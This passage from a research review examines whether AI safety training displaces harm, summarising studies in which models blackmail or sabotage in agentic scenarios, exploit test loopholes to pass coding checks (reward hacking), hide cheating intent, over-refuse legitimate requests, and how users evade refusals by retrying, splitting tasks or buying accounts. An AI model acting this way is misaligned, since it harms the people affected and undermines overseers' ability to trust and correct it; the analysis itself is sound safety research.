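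Cartagena and Teixeira tested models that had already learned to refuse, as did Gupta and colleagues. Both found that models often refuse a request in words but still make the tool call. Neither study measured the models before their refusal training, so neither can show whether this is a coverage gap, incomplete diffusion or displacement.

Nawal and colleagues came closer to answering this with a small before-and-after test. They already knew that their seven open-weight models opened a web page for 95% to 100% of requests to summarise it, but for only 8% to 90% of requests to use it for something harmful. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed how often the models opened the page by 19 percentage points on average, and replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. Some of this caution may have come from the developers' refusal training.

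The researchers then trained each model further on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples contained a tool. The table shows how often each model called the web tool for 296 other harmful requests before and after this training, and how often it still called the tool for harmless requests afterwards.

| Model | Calls for harmful requests | Calls for harmless requests after training |
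|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9%, then 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5%, then 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3%, then 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2%, then 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3%, then 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8%, then 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6%, then 99.0% | 100% |

The first three models show a diffusion of benefits from text to tool calls, although a quarter to a half of the harmful requests still led to a call. Llama-3.2-3B probably shows some diffusion too, but it also stopped calling the tool for about a fifth of harmless requests. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, so the absence of harmful calls is not evidence that they had learned to recognise them.

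Qwen's harmful tool calls jumped after it was trained against harmful text, but the training seems to have damaged the model rather than displaced the behaviour. The model had started to produce the opening of a tool call over and over. Displacement requires the original route to be blocked, and this model had not learned to refuse.

The differences between the models may have a common cause. In a separate experiment, Nawal and colleagues altered each model's activity along its text-refusal direction as it decided whether to call the tool. This reduced calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and raised them by 12 in Qwen. Text training also reduced calls most in Mistral-Nemo, then in Hermes, then in Llama-3.1-8B, and raised them in Qwen. Refusals may spread from text to tools to the extent that a model represents the two decisions similarly, as they seem to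 spread between languages. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since one had broken down and the researchers chose the strength of the alteration separately for each.

The pilot has other weaknesses. It trained each model only once and had no control model trained on the harmless examples alone. Such a control would probably strengthen the case for diffusion, since Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary further training tends to weaken refusals. The pilot also counted tool calls rather than harmful answers, and a model can still answer from what it knows without opening the page. Its tool could only read pages, so the results may not apply to tools that send money or delete files.

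Stronger evidence of diffusion comes from Anthropic, though for a different kind of harm. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional scenarios in which a model working with tools has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, without any user asking it to. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity in 22% of runs.

The researchers considered whether some part of Anthropic's training had encouraged this behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because the safety training had hardly covered tool use, so the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including stories about rogue AI. In their experiments, training against harmful behaviour improved the model's conduct in these scenarios, which counts against the idea that such training had moved the harm there.

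The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma they face and the model gives advice, with no tools involved. Misconduct in the tool scenarios fell to about 1%. Before this training, Claude had revised the advice to better match the principles Anthropic has written for it. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%.

This second version is close to the control that the pilot lacked, because it used the same kind and format of conversation and differed only in the quality of the answers. The fall to 1% is therefore good evidence that training in text can change what a model does with tools. The effect may depend on teaching the model reasons for behaving well. When the researchers trained it on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the model simply behaved well, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers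 with more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Training on stock refusals might therefore affect tool use much less than training on good advice did.

Developers can also include tools in the training. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises about harmful requests, added descriptions of irrelevant tools, and varied the instructions. Conduct in the tool scenarios then improved somewhat faster than with the plain exercises. The MOSAIC method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) goes further by training an agent on whole tasks with tools, with refusal as an explicit option. Another model compares two attempts at the same task and picks the safer one for the training to favour. Tool calls then become part of the treated area, and the place to check for displacement is whatever this training leaves out.

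### Newer agents

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their developers now test harmful tool use separately from chat. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, refused malicious requests to a coding agent much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The two models otherwise handled harmful requests in broadly similar ways, so a test confined to chat would have missed most of this change.

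Later Claude models have roughly held that level. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was at least as safe as Opus 4.8 across its agent tests, and that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use difficult cases based on real conversations and score the model's actions as well as its final answer. GPT-6 Astra detected harm in requests to agents more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided more harmful actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists fraud and planning violent attacks as examples of such requests.

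Astra also did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult chat requests. If safer chat had pushed harm into tool calls, we would expect the tool results to get worse, but they improved. This is evidence against large displacement between these two models, at least for the kinds of request OpenAI tested. It is weaker evidence of diffusion from chat to tool use, because OpenAI changed much else between the versions, and the safer actions may come from training on tool use itself.

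## How training can move harmful behaviour inside a model

Training can move harmful behaviour even when no user is trying to get round a refusal. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely, and sometimes these are harmful.

### How training can succeed while refusals fall

Developers who train a model on pairs of better and worse answers often use a separate program to score its answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that skips the scoring program and adjusts the model directly on the pairs. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

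loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model currently gives an answer y with probability π(y), and gave it with probability π₀(y) before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to its earlier version.

The loss shrinks as the bracket grows, and the bracket is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) has grown. So the loss depends on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, not on how likely either one is.

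Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request with a polite refusal, a curt refusal that is marked as worse in the training data, or compliance. The table shows invented probabilities for these responses before training and two possible results of training.

| | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Compliance | Ratio of preferred to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
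| Result A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Result B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |

In result A, the ratio improves from 0.75 to 4, but the total probability of a refusal falls from 0.70 to 0.25. In result B, the model refuses slightly more often than before. The loss is the same in both cases (it falls from 0.69 to 0.61 with β at 0.1), so a developer who watched only the loss could not tell the two results apart.

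DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even though each update is meant to raise that answer's probability as well as lower the rejected one's. The model computes both answers with the same parameters, so if it represents them similarly, making one less likely can make the other less likely too.

### Refusal training that led to compliance

Several research groups had noticed that preferred answers often become less likely during this kind of training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" and investigated which answers became more likely instead.

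Razin and colleagues first trained models on a single statement to which the model replies in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost probability, but mainly to versions of the same word with different spacing or capitals. They call the first outcome catastrophic and the second benign, much as criminologists distinguish malign from benign displacement.

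A simplified example may explain how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. In this example, two numbers describe each word, one for its meaning (−1 for negative, 1 for positive) and one for how common it is as a one-word reply. If "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−1, 0), subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), because their shared negative meaning cancels out. In the mathematical analysis by Razin and colleagues, words outside the pair gain according to how well they line up with this difference. "Yes", at (1, 1), lines up well because it is also a common one-word reply.

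They then trained two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and if only one was a refusal, the researchers marked it as the better answer. If both answers refused or neither did, another program chose the better one. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of cases both answers were refusals, much like the pair "No" and "Never".

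The training made both models refuse less. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on requests kept out of the training. Harmful behaviour clearly rose, but this is more like a crime prevention measure that backfires than the displacement criminologists describe, because in most pairs the training had suppressed a refusal, not a harmful answer.

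To predict which pairs cause the problem, Razin and colleagues developed a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model processes an answer, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Adding up these lists over the whole answer gives S⁺ for the preferred answer and S⁻ for the rejected one, and the score is:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The total is large when the lists point in the same direction, so a high score means the rejected answer overlaps strongly with the preferred one.

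The researchers sorted a general collection of preference pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict the losses, so a model can represent two answers almost identically even when their text differs.

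Razin and colleagues also used the score to prevent the fall in refusals. They adjusted it for the length of the answers, kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, and trained the models again. Refusal rates then rose. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Developers who use this remedy therefore have to discard at least 85% of their data or collect pairs whose answers differ more clearly.

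Even a basic test after training would have revealed this failure, because the refusal rate fell on the same requests that the models had trained on. Harm that moves to a language or tool that nobody tests is much harder to notice.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified another way for a preferred answer to lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the lost probability goes to whichever answer was most likely before.

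To calculate the probability of each possible next word, a language model gives every word a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. A training step that makes one word less likely lowers that word's score by η(1 − p), where p is the word's probability and η is the step size. The same step raises every other word's score by η times that word's own probability, so the most likely of the other words gets the largest increase.

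In a simplified example that treats each whole answer as a single word, compliance starts with a probability of 0.70, a good refusal with 0.25 and a bad refusal with 0.05. One training step against the bad refusal, with η = 1, changes these to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The good refusal loses more probability than the bad one, although the training did not target it. If the starting probabilities of compliance and the good refusal were swapped, the same step would raise the good refusal to about 0.81 and reduce compliance to about 0.18. The squeezing effect strengthens whatever the model was already most likely to do, so it is most dangerous in a model that usually complies.

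Ren and Sutherland tested this by applying DPO to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected ones, and none became more likely. The missing probability had gone to the text formed by taking the model's most likely next word at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. Such text is often repetitive, so in this experiment the probability seems to have gone more to dull answers than to harmful ones.

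The squeezing effect should be weaker when the model generated the rejected answer, because a model rarely generates an answer to which it assigns a very low probability. In the refusal experiment, however, the models had generated both answers in every pair, and refusals still fell, so the similarity between the two answers probably explains the drop better.

Ren and Sutherland propose training the model on both the preferred and rejected answers before applying DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than the ordinary version's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Developers might hesitate to use this method if the rejected answers are harmful, because they would first have to teach the model to give them.

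Other researchers have changed the loss function. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected answer depending on how likely the preferred and rejected answers currently are. It also describes an earlier method, DPO-Positive, that stops the preferred answer from becoming less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term intended to keep the combined probability of the two answers constant.

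In the invented example, if training kept the combined probability of the two refusals at 0.70, the preferred refusal would rise to 0.65 when the rejected one fell to 0.05, and compliance would stay at 0.30. Training would then not increase harm, but it could not reduce it either, because both answers in the pair are refusals. To reduce harm, the rejected answer has to be a harmful one.

Researchers disagree about whether to discard the troublesome pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that pairs of similar answers are useful if developers train on them differently, and reports better results than two earlier changes to the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

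### Closing one rewarded shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scores well. If a shortcut scores as well as an honest solution, training can strengthen the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can block a shortcut when they find it, but training will then strengthen whatever else scores well.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this directly. They trained a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on programming contest problems and rewarded it based on the share of tests its programs passed. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer, exit before the tests had finished, or change the file that controls how the tests run. The researchers counted a program as cheating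 if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete set of tests.

After about 180 training steps, 40% of the model's programs cheated. The researchers then copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. In three copies, they closed two of the loopholes and left the third open. After 60 more steps, 49% to 61% of those copies' programs used the open loophole, depending on which one it was.

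With all three loopholes open, cheating levelled off at about 65% of programs. If each cheating program used only one loophole, at most one of the three could have reached 49% while all three were open, so closing two loopholes must have increased the use of the third in at least two of the three cases. This is displacement in the full sense because closing some routes increased harm through another, with a copy that had every loophole open as the control. Total cheating also hardly fell. The open loophole accounted for 85–91% of the cheating in each copy with two loopholes closed, so the totals were roughly 54–72%.

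The result resembles that of the British steering locks, which protected only new cars, so thieves could steal older ones instead. When the researchers instead closed every route by switching another copy to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the model wrote more programs that really worked.

This improvement depended on the complete tests staying in place. When the researchers brought back the tests with loopholes after 80 steps, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had also remained about as good at explaining how a fixed set of cheating programs exploited the tests, so the training had suppressed the cheating without removing what the model had learned about it.

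In real training, developers don't know all the loopholes in advance, and patches may miss the cause. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated social rules, and the researchers patched the loopholes as the models found them. Many patches fixed only the visible form of a loophole, and later outputs often used the same mechanism in a subtler way. Loopholes kept accumulating over 100 rounds of training. However, many of the later outputs scored poorly, so the patches may have made exploitation less rewarding even where they didn't stop it.

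Penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can also teach it to hide its intent and keep cheating, which makes the cheating harder to detect.

### Behaviour that remains or returns

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated ones. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is a gap in the training's coverage rather than displacement, because the agentic misbehaviour remained where the training had not reached it. Similarly, refusals learned in text often fail to stop tool calls.

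Suppressed behaviour can also return after later training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this by training models to misbehave, suppressing the behaviour in several ways, and then training the models further. One model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a note claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a hint made the model change a correct answer to the planted wrong one.

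The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The middle column is for ordinary supervised training on correct answers. The last column is for PEARL, a method the researchers developed, which starts the model partway through a cheating answer and rewards it for recovering. The last two rows show separate tests, each starting from the suppressed model.

| Stage | Supervised training | PEARL |
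|---|---|---|
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| After suppression | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 new examples of cheating | 35.5% | 21.8% |

After supervised suppression, unrelated training almost doubled the cheating rate. But the new rate was still less than half that of the original model, which followed the hints 26.1% of the time before anyone had taught it to cheat.

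Training on new examples of cheating had a much larger effect, but the researchers were teaching the behaviour again, so this is hardly evidence that it had remained hidden in the model. The original training also used 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, and raised the rate by 44 percentage points. After supervised suppression, 2,000 examples raised it by only 30 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of examples differed, but it doesn't suggest that the suppressed model relearned cheating more easily than it first learned it. The fast return in the coding experiment does suggest easier relearning. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so they don't show which result is typical.

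He and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending expired medication to someone who was bored. Supervised training on general safety examples reduced these answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, and later training on unrelated reasoning tasks hardly changed the rate. Training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8%. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2%.

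In these tests the same behaviour came back, and the researchers did not measure whether a different one had replaced it in the meantime. That matters because a fall in cheating can come with other changes in the model. When they applied an unlearning method to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, its cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but its accuracy on questions with hints also fell, from 9.7% to 0.7%. The model stopped choosing the planted answers but did not choose the correct ones instead, so the low cheating rate mostly reflects damage to the model.

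### Open and hidden bias

Training might also stop a model from stating a prejudice but not from acting on it in less obvious ways. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared how models treated speakers of African American English and of standard American English. The models' open statements about Black people were much more positive than their judgements of speakers of African American English, whom they matched with less prestigious jobs. Training on human preferences widened this gap by reducing the open bias. The hidden bias remained, but there was little sign that it had grown to replace the open bias.

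Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven newer models for nine kinds of bias, using tasks that ranged from open to hidden. In an open task, the model might choose whether a Brahmin, from a high Indian caste, or a Chamar, from a low one, should lead a temple committee. In a hidden task, it might fill in the missing caste in a sentence that describes someone as pure and sacred. They conclude that safety training redirects bias from open tasks to hidden ones.

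Their figures give little support to that conclusion. Models chose the stereotypical option 98% of the time when asked who should receive authority or resources, and 82% of the time when completing sentences, a less obvious test. They refused the questions more often than the sentence completions, but not often enough to make stereotypical answers less common there. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, refused 22.9% of the questions and gave stereotypical answers to nearly all the rest. It refused only 1.6% of the sentence completions, and 57% of its answers there were stereotypical.

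Another open task gave very different results. When asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, the models chose the stereotypical one only slightly more than half the time. The differences therefore seem to depend on the task at least as much as on how openly it tests for bias. Kumar and colleagues also did not test the models before safety training, so they cannot show that any bias moved.

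They did find that the models refused more often when a sentence linked a group to something negative than when it linked the group to something positive. The refusal rates were 13.6% and 3.4% for race, and 8.7% and 1.0% for caste. A model might therefore refuse to call a low-caste person polluted but still call a high-caste person pure, which implies much the same ranking. The positive stereotypes may simply have remained because safety training targeted them less.

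In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make them refuse less often. The models then gave biased answers that their refusals would normally have hidden. This suggests that the biases remained after training, although altering a model's activity may also change its answers in other ways.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias in three small models and found that some biases got worse. They tested the models before and after training on nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. One question describes parents choosing between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a good preschool teacher. The right response is that there isn't enough information to tell. Another version includes enough detail to answer the question.

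Overall, training against gender bias improved the models on most of the other characteristics. But on questions without enough information to answer, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance. Accuracy on such questions also fell for sexual orientation and disability. The average across questions with and without enough information had hidden these declines.

This looks like displacement from one bias to another, but the models may instead have become more willing to name someone whatever the topic. Half of the training questions did contain enough information, and on those the training penalised answering that nobody could tell. Accuracy also counts a guess that contradicts a stereotype as just as wrong as one that follows it. Training a control model on neutral questions in the same format, and counting the two kinds of guess separately, would help to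 show whether prejudice itself had increased.

Paraschou and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of Llama 3 70B with and without safety training. When the context was ambiguous, the version with safety training often failed to represent race early in its processing. That may have kept its safeguards from activating, which could make hidden bias worse.

### Forbidden words and white bears

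In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and colleagues told people not to think of a white bear, an instruction that can make the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They tested instructions in a prompt, not training, so their results show how a model responds to a prohibition it has just read.

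In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 136 situations related to 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and self-harm. For example, one prompt only asked it to describe an Arctic environment, another also asked it to include a white bear, and a third told it not to mention one. The concept's name or a synonym appeared in 48.3% of the texts when the prompt asked for the concept, 10% when the prompt gave no instruction about it, and 0% when the prompt forbade it.

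However, the texts written under the prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than those written with no instruction. The average difference, 0.012 on a measure of similarity, was statistically significant. The difference was about the same when the prompt described the concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in the Arctic, so repetition of the name alone can't explain the effect.

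Compared with giving no instruction, the prohibition eliminated the word and very slightly increased related content. This increase may come from mentioning the concept at all rather than from forbidding it. The models wrote texts much closer to the concept when asked to include it than when told not to. They therefore did not show the strongest form of the white bear effect, in which a prohibition brings a thought to mind more than an invitation does.

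The researchers could also detect the forbidden concept in the model's internal activity while it wrote. This is weaker evidence of a hidden problem than it may seem, because a model has to represent a concept to follow an instruction to avoid it.

The related content was not necessarily harmful either. When prompted not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. A measure of similarity would count these texts as leakage because they are close in meaning to the forbidden concept, but many developers would want a model to respond this way.

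## What users do when a model refuses

A user whose request is refused usually still wants the same thing, and can take any of the steps in the table below. An offender who finds a door locked has similar choices. The factors criminologists use to predict displacement (motivation, familiarity and a suitable opportunity nearby) should therefore apply more directly to users than to anything that happens inside a model.

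If they do apply, casual users should rarely try anything beyond the easiest options. A bored teenager who wants a cruel picture of a classmate might repeat the request, which takes seconds, but probably won't buy a powerful computer and learn to run an image model on it. A professional fraudster has a reason to go further and may already know who sells accounts.

| Next step | What it takes | What the refusing company sees |
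|---|---|---|
| Stop | nothing | no further request |
| Settle for something lawful | a change of aim | a harmless request |
| Ask again | a few seconds | another request, perhaps reworded |
| Open another account | new details, or money for a bought account | a new customer, unless it can link the two |
| Move to a laxer service | finding one and trusting it | no further request |
| Run an open-weight model | a good computer and some skill | no further request |
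| Do without AI | time, skill or ready-made tools | no further request |

Four of these seven steps look the same to the company, because it sees users leave but not where they go. The person has given up in only one of those four. The missing information limits nearly all the evidence on this question.

### Giving up or asking again

Some of the most direct figures on what users do after a refusal come from story writing. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined requests for stories in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Of the sensitive prompts that users sent after a refusal, 17% repeated an earlier prompt, compared with 8% of those sent after the model had answered. Refusals therefore seem to have roughly doubled the rate of repetition. Some users may have repeated a prompt after an answer because they wanted another version of the same story.

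For the average user, about 36% of the repeats got past the refusal. Among users who tried both, a repeat worked about four times as often in a new conversation as in the same one, probably because the earlier refusal was no longer in the model's context. Multiplying 17% by 36% suggests that about 6 in every 100 of these follow-up prompts were successful repeats. A successful repeat is a failure of the block rather than displacement, because the harm takes the same route as before.

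The earlier retry calculation needed the share of refused users who keep trying, and the 17% does not measure that either. It leaves out users who sent nothing more, whether they gave up or went elsewhere, and it does not count a reworded request as a repeat.

Most jailbreaks in the study, meaning prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, were not reactions to a refusal in the same chain of related prompts. Among chains that contained a jailbreak and had more than one prompt, the first jailbreak was the opening prompt 83% of the time. Users may have learned to expect a refusal from earlier conversations or from other people, just as a burglar who has heard about new locks brings tools. Researchers who look only at what happens straight after a refusal will miss these users.

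Logs may also be misleading about users who change their request after a refusal. A person who wanted an explicit story about a real colleague might settle for one about an invented character, and the log would show an ordinary request that the model granted. The refusal would have succeeded, but it would be hard to tell from the log that the user hadn't just changed the subject.

Determined users learn from refusals. Google described a hacker who asked its Gemini model for help with an attack and was refused. The hacker tried again with an innocent-sounding pretext, got useful information, and kept using the pretext for several weeks. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets involved and used what it learned to make Gemini refuse such requests. It could do this only because the hacker had stayed with Gemini.

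OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts. When the model refused direct requests for malicious code, the operator asked for separate components and then probably assembled them. Users can also divide a task among several models, so that each receives only a part that looks harmless.

### A new account

A ban goes further than a refusal because it blocks the customer rather than a single request, but the customer may come back under another name. In the same report, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after the company had disrupted it once. The operation then used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

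Some hackers prepare for bans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China that used or tried to use software to register accounts automatically, or to pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A group with many accounts can keep using the others when one is banned.

But pooling accounts also saves money, because it lets users exploit free trials and avoid usage limits. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices for AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, and attributes the trade to the cost of legitimate access. Many buyers may want nothing that a model would refuse. Still, demand for accounts on the leading services rose, when we might have expected it to fall if refusals were driving criminals away in large numbers.

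Other offenders steal access to models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into companies and took the keys that let those companies' software use AI models. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the criminals' own accounts would not have stopped them, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

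People who buy an account also risk being scammed. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied cybercrime forums and found requests for help evading bans and a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts. From January 2026 they also saw a notable increase in scams, many offering fake access to Claude. These scams resemble the fake booters that British police ran partly to make customers distrust the market, except that here offenders are deceiving each other.

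### A laxer service or a model at home

A user who leaves a well-guarded chatbot needs an alternative. From 2023, sellers on the forums advertised chatbots without safeguards, supposedly built for crime. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these products but very little discussion of anyone using them successfully. The apparent developers of one well-known product withdrew it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said anyone could get the same results, or better, by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

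Some of these services do not take the user to a different model. TechAfrica News (2026), summarising Google's findings, reports that one underground service claimed to have its own AI but relied on commercial models. If the company behind such a model cuts off the reseller, all the reseller's customers lose access at once.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) nevertheless reports that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025. This is compatible with the forum study, because a market can grow while its products remain poor. Hughes and colleagues note that newcomers to these forums have long spent money on trivial criminal services, partly to feel they belong.

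Interest in the special chatbots declined after early 2024, and forum members turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models. By late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some then turned to open-weight models, which they could run offline. A jailbreak for such a model keeps working because no company can update the copy on a user's machine. But forum members found these models slower and generally much less useful, and running them took significant computing resources. Users who switched therefore got less help, though this loss should shrink as open-weight models improve.

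OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the clearest account of a determined user. In mid-October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The draft plan had six parts, including spreading negative comments and using fake email accounts to send complaints while posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests.

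At the end of the month, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report broadly followed the earlier draft but left out one of the six parts. OpenAI found matching posts online that did not appear to come from its models, and concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Before the user came back, someone reading the log might have concluded that the refusal had worked.

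It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. The refusal may have displaced the request to one of those models, or the staff may have finished the plan without AI. The user already had a detailed draft, so the refusal may have hindered the operation very little either way. OpenAI only learned that the campaign had continued because the user returned to the same account for help with the paperwork.

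Users do not always choose a laxer model, even when one is easily available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users who probably worked from China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so they reached it through virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the groups, but it wrote many of the groups' other posts. OpenAI says it cannot determine why they chose American models over Chinese ones. They may have used what they already knew, as burglars do, or preferred the quality of the American models' English.

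Users can also move between models within one company. Anthropic says the misuse it reported between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, apart from one case in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. The safeguards may have kept offenders on the other models, but the difference may also be because the public could use Fable for only part of that period. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't evidence of how common misuse is on each model.

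The reports from all three companies are limited because the companies choose which cases to publish and outsiders usually can't examine the underlying data. Measuring displacement would also require records that follow the same people from one service to another, like the records of visitors to seized booters.

### Do safeguards stop people with little skill?

Hughes and colleagues offer the best evidence on less skilled offenders. They collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

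They conclude that safeguards make AI harder to use for crime on a large scale, especially for beginners. Their evidence is users' frustration with short-lived jailbreaks and their move to weaker offline models. In 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate, which also suggests that the companies had blocked the easier ones.

They also found, however, that beginners got little out of chatbots without safeguards. Forum members reported that these tools failed to produce usable code unless the user knew enough to guide them and correct their mistakes. For beginners in 2023 and 2024, lack of skill may have been a bigger obstacle than refusals, in which case removing the refusals would have made little difference.

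Most of these beginners also had an easy alternative. Cybercrime already relied on ready-made scripts that people sold or gave away on the same forums, and a beginner could use one without understanding it. In the criminologists' terms, the opportunity was nearby and familiar. A beginner might go back to those scripts after a chatbot refused to help, but the scripts and much of the harm existed before the chatbot.

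Skilled members mostly used AI for ordinary programming, which models have no reason to refuse. Many forum members took up Claude from January 2026, but they still used it overwhelmingly for general coding. Refusals therefore did not affect much of the help offenders received.

Anthropic gives a more alarming picture of 2026. It says that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and describes individuals who used Claude to attack many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic picked out its most notable cases, but it could see what its models had done. Hughes and colleagues saw a broad range of people, but only through posts on forums that anyone can join, and successful offenders may keep quiet or belong to private groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that success on a large scale would normally produce a trade in new tools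 on the forums, and they did not find one.

If Anthropic is right about how models are changing, the forum evidence from 2023 and 2024 may understate how much refusals prevent now. Refusing help that would have been useless to a beginner prevents little, but a refusal can prevent much more once the model is able to do the work itself.

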